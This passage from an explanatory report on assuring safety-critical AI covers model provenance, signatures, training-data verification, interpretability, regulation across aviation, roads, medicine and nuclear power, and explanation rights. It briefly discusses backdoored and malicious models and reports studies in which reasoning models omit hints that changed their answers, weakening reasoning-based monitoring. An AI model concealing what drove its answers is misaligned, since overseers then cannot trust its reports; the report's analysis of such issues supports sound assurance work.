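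A bill of materials is a list, usually machine-readable, of everything that went into a product. If researchers discover that a public image model contains a backdoor, a company with good lists can identify within minutes which of its products use that model. But the list is only as complete as the suppliers' records. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) observes that most suppliers release only the parameters, if they release anything. Google, for instance, published the parameters of its Gemma model without the training details. A bill of materials for a product built on Gemma could name the model but would contain little information about its data.

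A signature lets customers detect tampering with a model file. The supplier runs the file through a function that produces a short code, called a hash. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and customers check the signature with the matching public key. The checks in the University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* include confirming that the publisher is real and comparing the file's checksum, which serves the same purpose as a hash. An unsigned checksum on the download page gives weaker protection, because an attacker who replaces the file may be able to replace the checksum too.

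*Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems* (Hu and Prakash, 2024) cites an analysis by the security company JFrog that found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Some could run an attacker's code on the user's computer. A valid signature proves that a model came from the supplier unaltered, but not that the supplier trained it well.

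*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give a verifier the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier reruns training for some of the intervals and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. If a developer has falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals and the verifier reruns 100 at random, the chance of including at least one false interval is about 65%. The verifier can also test whether the model does better on the data it supposedly saw most recently, since models partly memorise their training examples.

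This could replace a supplier's assurances with evidence, but the supplier has to cooperate and the verifier needs considerable computing power. It proves only where the weights came from. A model trained on the German road images in the earlier stop-sign example would pass such a check, even though the images show the wrong country's roads.

#### Evidence the product maker can create

The pump maker's strongest evidence is a test on its own data, because it can estimate the failure rate from a representative sample of real orders, whatever data the supplier trained on. To claim fewer than one misread order in 1,000 with 95% confidence, it needs the model to read about 3,000 orders without an error. At two minutes per order, a pharmacist would need about 100 hours to check the results. The company must repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, so a contract that guarantees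 a fixed version is valuable.

A smaller test can reveal unannounced changes. Suppose the company sends the same 300 orders every night and compares the answers with the previous ones. If an update changes the answers to 1% of orders, the chance that at least one of the 300 changes is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Many general-purpose models generate text partly at random, so the company would have to switch off the randomness or compare error rates instead of single answers. A changed answer shows that the old evidence may no longer apply, but not whether the new model is better or worse.

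When a company fine-tunes a bought-in model by continuing its training on the company's own examples, it can fully document this second stage of development. It can set data requirements, check labels and keep a development log. But the model still retains whatever it learned in the first stage. Hu and Prakash regard undiscovered bias in open datasets and pretrained models as a significant problem for safety assurance.

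The company can also limit what the model is able to do. Hawkins and colleagues note that a learned component can need less assurance if a conventional one provides redundancy. The pump could store a maximum rate for each drug, and ordinary code could reject any higher rate. A reviewer can read that code, so showing that the pump never exceeds the selected drug's limit requires no evidence about the model. But if the model selects the wrong drug, the code will apply the wrong limit.

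The rate of remaining errors is easy to estimate but harder to bound. Suppose the model misreads one order in 200 and the table catches 80% of the errors. One order in 1,000 then reaches the nurse with a mistake. If the nurse catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, one order in 10,000 reaches the patient with an error. But the mistakes that get past the table are the ones that look plausible, so the nurse may catch a smaller share of them than of mistakes in general. Hawkins and colleagues also ask engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

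#### Looking inside the model

A product maker that has the model's weights, or a supplier willing to analyse them, can study how the model works. Some of the successful teams in the auditing experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's intermediate values into many features that people can often name. An auditor can then see which features are active when the model gives a suspicious answer.

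Lindsey and colleagues traced such features through an Anthropic model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer and another determined that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

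Such an analysis can support a safety-case claim about the cases the analysts examined. An assurer might learn that the pump model recognises "mcg" as micrograms through a mechanism that should work for any drug. This would give them reason to expect correct answers on drugs outside the test set. But an analysis that succeeds on a quarter of prompts leaves much of a model's behaviour unexplained, and the prompts where it fails may be the ones that matter for safety.

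#### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assurer may be able to read it without access to the model's weights. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of possible safety arguments for advanced AI, ranked arguments from such reasoning among the best for practicality, strength and use with very powerful systems, though no argument it compared received full marks on all three.

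A model's written reasoning needs to be treated with care because it can omit something that changed the model's answer. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, so a product maker would have to repeat the test on the version it uses.

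A mention rate of 25% makes silence weak evidence. Suppose an assurer thinks there is a 20% chance that an irrelevant note in the patient's record influenced the pump model's answer. The reasoning does not mention the note. If the model would mention such an influence a quarter of the time, and would never mention one that did not exist, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16.

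In Priyadershi and colleagues' driving experiments, too, the written reasoning sometimes stayed the same when the planned path changed. Written reasoning is more useful for finding faults. If the pump model's reasoning gives a patient's weight as 700 kg, a simple program can stop the order at once. But some suppliers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which might leave out the sentence that reveals the mistake.

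### A driving system that takes instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions, often with a commentary in plain language. Renz and colleagues (2025) built SimLingo, a research system of this kind, on a small pretrained model for images and text. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) used SimLingo to work out what a safety case for such a system could look like.

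They were concerned with hazards that come from the user, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. The researchers listed five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They asked what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They also took the unusual step of listing safe instructions and their expected outcomes.

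The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context includes three important limits:

- SimLingo runs in CARLA, a driving simulator.
- It has a camera as its sensor.
- Simulated vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

Two of the claims below it are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Refusal can also be dangerous, for example when a passenger sees a child and tells the car to stop. Yu and colleagues instead justify the second claim by saying that SimLingo must accept safe instructions to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. That reason is based on the simulator's scoring system, but an assurer would want one based on harm to people.

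In the last step of their method, Yu and colleagues search the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. This is practical for a system that somebody else built, but it makes the safety case depend on what the original developers chose to record. Yu and colleagues' argument does not rely on evidence about the training data for either the driving system or the pretrained model inside it, so it gives an assurer no reason to expect good behaviour with instructions unlike those in the tests.

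Some claims are also too vague to test. One is that SimLingo can "process information properly" from the camera, but a tester would need to know which objects it must detect, at what distance and how often. Yu and colleagues describe the work as an initial approach and plan to add arguments about ambiguous and hostile instructions.

Testing could strengthen the case where records are missing. To show with 95% confidence that SimLingo accepts fewer than 1% of dangerous instructions in each of the nine situations, testers would need about 300 tests per situation, or 2,700 in all, in which it accepts no dangerous instructions. The instructions would have to represent what passengers say, including slang, mistakes and requests in other languages. The result would hold only in the simulator, so a claim about real roads would need tests on real roads.

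Limiting the model's role would address some hazards more directly. A separate sensor could detect anything behind the car, and ordinary code could stop the car from reversing until the way is clear, whatever the passenger says and however SimLingo interprets it. The developers would have to change the design, because SimLingo relies on its camera. Such a rule would be much harder to write for overtaking, where safety depends on what several other drivers are about to do.

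## What do regulators ask to see?

A product maker has to negotiate with its supplier for records and access, but a regulator can refuse approval until it gets them. How much regulators ask for varies by industry, as does the legal force of their documents, which may be laws, proposals, guidance or voluntary standards. A developer may ignore guidance and voluntary standards, but approval may then be harder to get. As of December 2026, most of the detailed requirements about training data and model design are not yet binding.

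### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies across industries. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include safety components of many regulated products.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used. The developer must address the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, any gaps, and any biases that could affect health and safety, and must state its assumptions about what the data measure. Under such a rule, the maker of the US health-cost software would have had to write down that it treated a patient's cost as a measure of need.

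Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on sale, and Annex IV lists the contents. They include:

- what the model is designed to optimise, and the main design choices, with reasons and trade-offs
- any pretrained model from another organisation, and how the developer used or changed it
- the provenance of the training data, and the methods for selecting, labelling and cleaning them
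- the test data and performance measures, with dated and signed test reports
- measures that help users interpret the outputs.

Some products also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country authorises to assess them. The Act gives this body full access to the datasets where its task requires it. The body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed, and it must give reasons for its request. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, argued that a rigorous audit needs more than queries and documents.

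None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that extended the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The European Commission had wanted to link the dates to the arrival of technical standards, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that legislators chose fixed dates. Developers may therefore have to show that their data are "sufficiently representative" before any official standard explains how.

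Articles 10 and 11 of the Act do not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Instead, EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for those industries. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, nevertheless lists vehicles alongside medical devices among the products with the 2028 date.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has published the most detailed account in the four sectors of what evidence about a learned component should contain. The main text is a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024. EASA warns that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but offers it as a set of objectives that applicants can use until formal rules exist.

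At the centre of the paper is learning assurance, meaning evidence that the developer controlled the data and the training well enough to justify confidence in the resulting model. Engineers usually draw aviation software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through tests. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, gives a W-shaped version. The middle of the W is where the team trains a model and checks it, before building the version that will fly. For Pai's detector of No Entry signs at airports, the steps would be roughly these:

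1. Requirements: engineers derive the detector's requirements from those of the aircraft. They define its operational design domain, such as the airports, weather and cameras it must cope with.
2. Data management: the team collects, labels and divides images, and checks that they represent that domain.
3. Learning process management: the team chooses the algorithm, settings and performance measures, and records why.
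4. Training: the algorithm produces a trained model.
5. Learning process verification: the team measures the trained model on test data, including how stable its output is when the input changes slightly.
6. Model implementation: engineers convert the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification: they test that version on its own hardware and integrate it with the other equipment.
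8. Independent verification: a separate check returns to the data and the training, and engineers confirm that the component meets its original requirements.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) is one of several attempts to supply working methods for EASA's objectives. It regards the operational design domain as crucial to the developer's argument because the domain also determines which data the team selects. Testing the trained model and the inference model separately helps engineers locate a fault. If the detector passes at step 5 and fails at step 7, the conversion or the hardware is the likely cause, and collecting more images would waste time.

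EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform in use than in development. A standard bound for n independent test images, known as Hoeffding's inequality, holds with confidence 1 − d:

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in the test + √(ln(1/d) / 2n).

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. That is useful for a model that fails on 5% of images, but it is far larger than Pai's target of 2 failures in 10,000. Reducing the margin to the size of that target would take about 37 million images, even if the model passed every test. The earlier formula for tests with no failures needs only 15,000, because it accounts for the fact that a model with no observed failures probably fails rarely. An applicant could therefore submit a bound that is mathematically valid but much too loose to support the safety claim.

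The concept paper treats explainability separately from most of this. One set of objectives is for engineers, investigators and others who examine the system during development or after an operation. Another, in the human factors chapter, is for the crew. An engineer may want to know whether the detector relies on the shape of the sign or its colour, while a pilot needs to know within moments whether to trust a warning. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Neither kind of explanation replaces the verification steps, which is sensible because heat maps and attribution scores often mislead.

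EASA began turning this framework into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation. Bailey (2025) wrote in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built from explicit rules and knowledge) and operations in which the human user may be absent.

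In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, so applicants agree much of the evidence with EASA project by project. The effort required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. An AI tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently checks all its output.

### Roads

Two voluntary standards cover topics that the older ISO 26262 does not. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. One of the two newer standards, ISO 21448, deals with harm that occurs without such a fault, for example when low sun dazzles a working camera. Engineers look for conditions that trigger this kind of harm and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations. The developer sets the acceptance criteria.

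ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to AI. Under it, the team writes requirements for each dataset, analyses which gaps or errors in the data could cause a hazard, checks the data, and builds an assurance argument. AMLAS takes a similar approach. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes both standards as useful foundations but difficult to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data.

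Safety cases are also about to become legally required for automated driving in many countries. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations are two texts with similar technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, such as the United States and China, can put into their own law.

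Under both texts, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so with a safety case and a safety management system (the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk). An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities could also demand audits, demonstrations or more tests under the draft template, and would judge whether the manufacturer's simulations were credible.

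The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026. The UN notified member countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). If no more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to enter into force that month. With the template, each country starts its own legal process and explains in writing if it cannot adopt the text, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

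The EU already has a binding law of this kind. Its 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, require a safety management system and set criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and test results. They also give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets that target would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, if driving were the only evidence.

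None of this deals with neural networks in much detail. Sidley notes that the template requires no particular technology, so questions about training data mostly arise when an authority asks what supports a claim. A separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles as guidance for manufacturers and authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the May 2026 draft, which lists risks such as black-box behaviour, poor documentation and tampering with training data, and gives example practices for managing each. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's November agenda included a longer document on evidence for the driving rules, which covers the structure of the safety case.

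### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding rules for some kinds of medical software and broader guidance for the rest. One regulation covers software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limits, and submit results from a test whose protocol it wrote in advance. The test data must include enough cases to estimate performance in each important group, such as patients with a related disease or scans from a particular kind of machine.

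In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends that they explain how they collected and labelled the data, how they kept test data separate, and how performance varies between patient groups. It also recommends that they describe the model's inputs and structure, any pretrained model it builds on, and how they set the decision threshold. A reviewer with the list of inputs would have seen that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. Like other FDA guidance, the document would not bind manufacturers even if finalised.

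The FDA can also authorise retraining in advance. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. In it, the manufacturer sets out which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result would count as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An assurer can then judge the test for a future model before that model exists, so nobody can have adjusted the test to suit it.

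Many AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. This gives reviewers a standard of comparison, but a weakness in the older device's evidence can carry over. If the older device was tested on data from two hospitals, a new device may look adequate on equally narrow data.

The international principles are more general. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued ten in 2025, including keeping training and test data independent, using data that represent the intended patients, and testing the clinician and the model together. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles, under which manufacturers should tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A manufacturer with an opaque model can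 follow these transparency principles without explaining the model. In the EU, Articles 10 and 11 of the AI Act will add to existing device law from August 2028 for devices that need a notified body.

### Nuclear power

Companies that run nuclear sites in Britain must produce safety cases as a condition of their licence, and the law also requires them to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator, ONR, has no separate list of documents for AI, so its inspectors apply general guidance, including the two-part justification that combines good production with independent checks.

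ONR has been studying the subject for some years. In 2020 Adelard reviewed the effect of machine learning on ONR's safety principles. In 2023 ONR helped fund a trial in which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environment cases for AI systems. In 2024 ONR published its strategic approach to AI, and then a joint paper with the Canadian and US nuclear regulators.

Adelard's report for ONR, completed in March 2026, is a consultant's advice and not ONR's position. It recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including the people who supervise it, before those of the AI component. It concentrates on uses where the rest of the system can tolerate an unreliable model. For example, if a fixed barrier keeps a robot clearing waste from a decommissioned building away from anything fragile, the safety case can rest largely on the barrier. Adelard also warns that operators may need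 to recognise the symptoms of a failing model, so a licensee that relies on supervision would need evidence that its operators can do this.

### How the requirements compare

| Source and status in December 2026 | Data evidence | Design evidence | Explanation | Independent access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law; high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028) | Relevant, sufficiently representative data; origin, labels and gaps | Choices, reasons, trade-offs and pretrained parts | Measures that help users interpret outputs | Datasets where needed; the model as a last resort |
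| EASA concept paper and NPA 2025-07 (guidance and proposal) | Data that are complete and representative for the operating domain | Training choices; tests of the trained and onboard versions | Separate objectives for engineers and crews | Depends on the risk; details settled in each project |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (approved, not in force) | Whatever the safety case needs | Safety case and safety management system | Stored driving data, with help to interpret them | Review and audit by the approval authority |
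| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Requirements, checks and a safety analysis for each dataset | Reasons for the AI design, within an assurance argument | Possible supporting evidence | No right of access |
| US FDA (binding rules for some devices; guidance for others) | Separate test data covering important patient groups | Algorithm, inputs, pretrained parts and thresholds | Information on purpose and limits; logic if available | Review of the application; inspections |
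| UK nuclear regulation (binding licence conditions; general guidance) | No list specific to AI | Evidence of good production | No duty specific to AI | Independent checks; inspectors' legal powers |

#### Showing a property or producing a document

Some of these rules require data or a model to have a certain property, while others require only a description. In the invented pneumonia dataset, 400 of the 420 positive X-rays came from Hospital A. A developer can satisfy the Annex IV entry on provenance by reporting this accurately. Article 10 also requires the developer to show that the data are sufficiently representative of the patients for whom it will sell the device. EASA's objectives and the FDA's rule for urgent scans also require the data to have a certain property.

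A description is still valuable, because an assessor who doesn't know that two hospitals supplied the X-rays has no reason to ask about a third. But requiring developers to document their design choices may not prevent bad ones. A developer could state that its model predicts cost, explain that cost data are cheap and plentiful, and meet the requirement. To reject the model, a regulator would need a different rule, one about risk or suitability for the intended purpose.

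The UN driving rules require the whole vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and let the manufacturer decide which documents prove it. This suits an industry whose technology changes quickly, but it means an assurer has to work out which training records matter, whereas Annex IV would have supplied a list.

#### Where the threshold is missing

Aviation, road and nuclear regulators quantify acceptable failure, but none of the rules in the table translates those figures into a required amount of data. Article 10 requires "sufficiently" representative datasets, and the FDA's regulation requires "sufficient" numbers of cases. EASA funded a research project, MLEAP, that compares methods for checking whether a dataset is complete and representative, but these methods don't determine how much data is enough.

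The FDA's regulation comes closest to setting a threshold, because it requires the manufacturer to be able to give a confidence interval for each important group. If the software finds 45 of 50 strokes on scans from one make of machine, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. If it finds 450 of 500, the rate is the same but the interval runs from 87% to 92%. A reviewer can see that the first result is much less certain, but the regulation doesn't set a maximum width for the interval.

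There are good reasons not to set a minimum number of images by law. A developer could meet a quota of 100,000 with successive frames from a few drives. The right number also depends on the hazard, the variety of conditions and the strength of the other safeguards. And if the law set a minimum, developers might collect no more than that.

Leaving the threshold open also has a drawback, because the developer proposes it and different authorities may accept different answers. This matters most for the UN Regulation, since countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities in the draft would extend to a country that receives a vehicle approved elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the British representative's reply that the provision covered only the authority granting the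 approval. If that authority accepts weak evidence about winter driving, drivers in a snowier country may be at risk.

The lack of thresholds also affects which countries can use the rules. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but the UN template sets no quantitative performance requirements. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its regulations, although it may influence what American regulators consider credible evidence.

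If there is no official figure, an assurer can still require the developer to commit to one before testing, so that the developer can't choose a limit to fit the result. The FDA asks for a test protocol written in advance, and ISO 21448 calls for acceptance criteria. For example, a team developing a stop-sign detector might commit to accepting no more than 5 misses in 500 independent encounters in heavy rain. If it then records 9 misses, it has to collect more data, improve the detector or exclude heavy rain from the operating domain.

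## What do affected people, operators and investigators need?

Most documents that regulators request go to an assessor or stay with the developer. A patient, a passenger or a hospital doctor may never see them, although each has decisions to make about the same system. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Assurance transparency covers the human decisions behind a system throughout its life, including why the developers chose one dataset over another. Machine transparency covers what the system does, including the explanation of its outputs.

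A heat map on an X-ray provides machine transparency, while a record that the developers left out blurred X-rays, and why, provides assurance transparency. The two can overlap. For example, if a team changes its training data, the changed data belong to machine transparency, and the decision and the reason for it belong to assurance transparency.

Porter and colleagues value transparency because it helps people judge whether a system is beneficial, safe, fair and under human control. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, they say information should be true, relevant, clearly communicated and of the right amount, but they leave open how to establish the right amount. A practical starting point is to ask what the recipient has to decide, since information that couldn't change the decision is probably unnecessary.

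### Decisions and the time available for them

McDermid and colleagues list six reasons for wanting an explanation: clarity, compliance with the law, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenging a result, and improving the system. They also ask whether a person needs the explanation before, with or after the output. The table applies this approach to the invented pneumonia model and to Porter and colleagues' hypothetical robotaxi service, which carries passengers from a city's main railway station.

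| Person | Decision | When | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Accept treatment, ask for another test or complain | Before treatment, or after a suspected error | The chance that the result is wrong, and who is responsible |
| Passenger | Take the ride, or stop the car | Before booking and during the trip | Where the car can drive safely, and how to stop it |
| Pedestrian | Step into the road or wait | Within a second or two | Whether the car is driving itself and is going to stop |
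| Doctor | Act on the model's output or override it | While reading the X-ray | Error rates for similar patients, and reasons the doctor can check |
| Remote operator | Take control or let the car stop itself | Seconds before control is needed | What is going wrong, and how much time is left |
| Accident investigator | Identify the cause and recommend changes | Afterwards | Recordings, the exact model version and the design records |

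A patient often does not need to know how the model works. Suppose it finds 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without pneumonia. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, it will flag 90 correctly and 90 wrongly. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, which is a good reason to ask about another test. The patient could not learn this from a heat map or from the statement that the model is "90% accurate".

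The doctor needs similar figures before relying on the model at all. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends seven questions, including whether the study covered similar patients, how the developers defined the label, and who bears the consequences of a wrong output. Answering these mostly requires assurance transparency. Machine transparency becomes more useful when the doctor has a particular patient's result. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may help a doctor who has information the model lacks, such as a biopsy result that points to a different diagnosis.

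A remote operator has less time. At 50 km/h a car travels about 70 metres in five seconds, so an explanation that takes five seconds to read may arrive too late. In an example from Porter and colleagues, the car warns the operator that bad weather is degrading its sensors and that, unless conditions improve, a person will have to take over or the car will make an emergency stop. That message gives the cause, the condition and the consequence. The operator also needs enough skill and working controls to act on it, which no explanation can supply. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers would find explanations useful while the car is moving. They suggest that developers might justify using a more powerful model that can be explained only after an incident.

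Pedestrians face a different problem because they can't opt out. Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for a trustworthy regulator to consent on people's behalf when asking everyone isn't feasible. They also set a demanding condition for launching a service, that no affected group could reasonably reject it. To apply that test, pedestrians or their representatives need to know how the risks fall on different groups. Suppose a robotaxi service reduces road injuries from 20 a year to 15, but injuries to wheelchair users rise from 1 to 3. Wheelchair users who saw only the total would see no reason to object.

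### Grading transparency

The engineering body IEEE has a standard, 7001-2021, that sets levels of transparency for five groups. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists these as users, people who certify systems, investigators, expert advisers in legal or administrative cases, and the wider public. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5. Their shortened definitions for robots include these two groups:

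| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
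| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for displaying the log |

Each investigator level includes the ones below it, but a developer can choose among the user levels. For the public, the first level requires a system to make clear that it is autonomous. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, since a robotaxi's cameras will record people who have not chosen to use it.

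A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robotaxi with a good manual and no recording device would therefore comply, so an assurer should ask which level the system reaches for each group. Winfield and colleagues make the same point and recommend using an ethical risk assessment to help choose the levels. In one of their examples, a company designing a hospital cleaning robot decides that investigators need only level 3, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A robotaxi has many behaviours and contains trained models, so its developer would struggle to justify stopping at level 3.

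An assurer can tell more easily from the levels whether a function is present than whether its answers are right. The draft requires information to be honest, but a robot asked "why did you just do that?" could give a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its action, so an assurer would still have to test its answers.

The same problem affects the logged reasons at level 4, but investigators have another option. With the exact sensor data and model version, they can reproduce a fixed model's output, then change one thing at a time to see what alters it. Storing the data takes a lot of space. An uncompressed high-definition frame is about 6.2 megabytes, so 30 seconds from one camera at 30 frames a second is about 5.6 gigabytes. Compressing the images saves space but changes some pixel values, so the manufacturer should check that the model gives the same outputs on the compressed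 version.

Even a perfect replay provides only machine transparency. A replay of the Tempe crash could have shown that Uber's car waited one second before emergency action, but investigators needed to know about Uber's design decisions to learn why it waited.

### What the law lets people ask for

EU law gives some people a right to information about AI systems, but the rights suit a rejected loan applicant better than a patient or a pedestrian. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give instructions to the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and human oversight, and help the deployer interpret the outputs. For the pneumonia model, the deployer would be the hospital, and Article 13 doesn't require it to pass the instructions on to patients. Article 13 does not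 yet apply, and neither do the Act's rules on data and documentation.

Article 86 of the Act gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (RGPD, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The version of the Act consolidated after the July 2026 amendments still includes this right (European Commission, *Article 86*).

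However, Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and it excludes the critical infrastructure on that list. Most diagnostic devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so patients diagnosed with them would get no explanation under Article 86. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would probably not qualify either. AlgoSoc adds that the right matters only where the person has no right to an explanation under data protection law. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which requires more than telling them that an AI system played a part.

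The Court of Justice of the European Union made an important data protection ruling in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and the dispute was then about what it had to disclose.

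The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might give the counterfactual explanation that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval.

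The ruling also limits what a company can withhold as a trade secret. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the affected person may see.

The right to an explanation has a large gap in medicine. It mainly concerns fully automated decisions, so it may not apply if a doctor considers the model's output before deciding. A customer refused a phone contract by an automated system may therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than a patient whose pneumonia the model missed. The patient might have to rely on other law, such as negligence or the rules on consent to treatment.

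### Do explanations improve decisions?

Giving doctors an explanation is worthwhile only if they can use it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) were to be causes.

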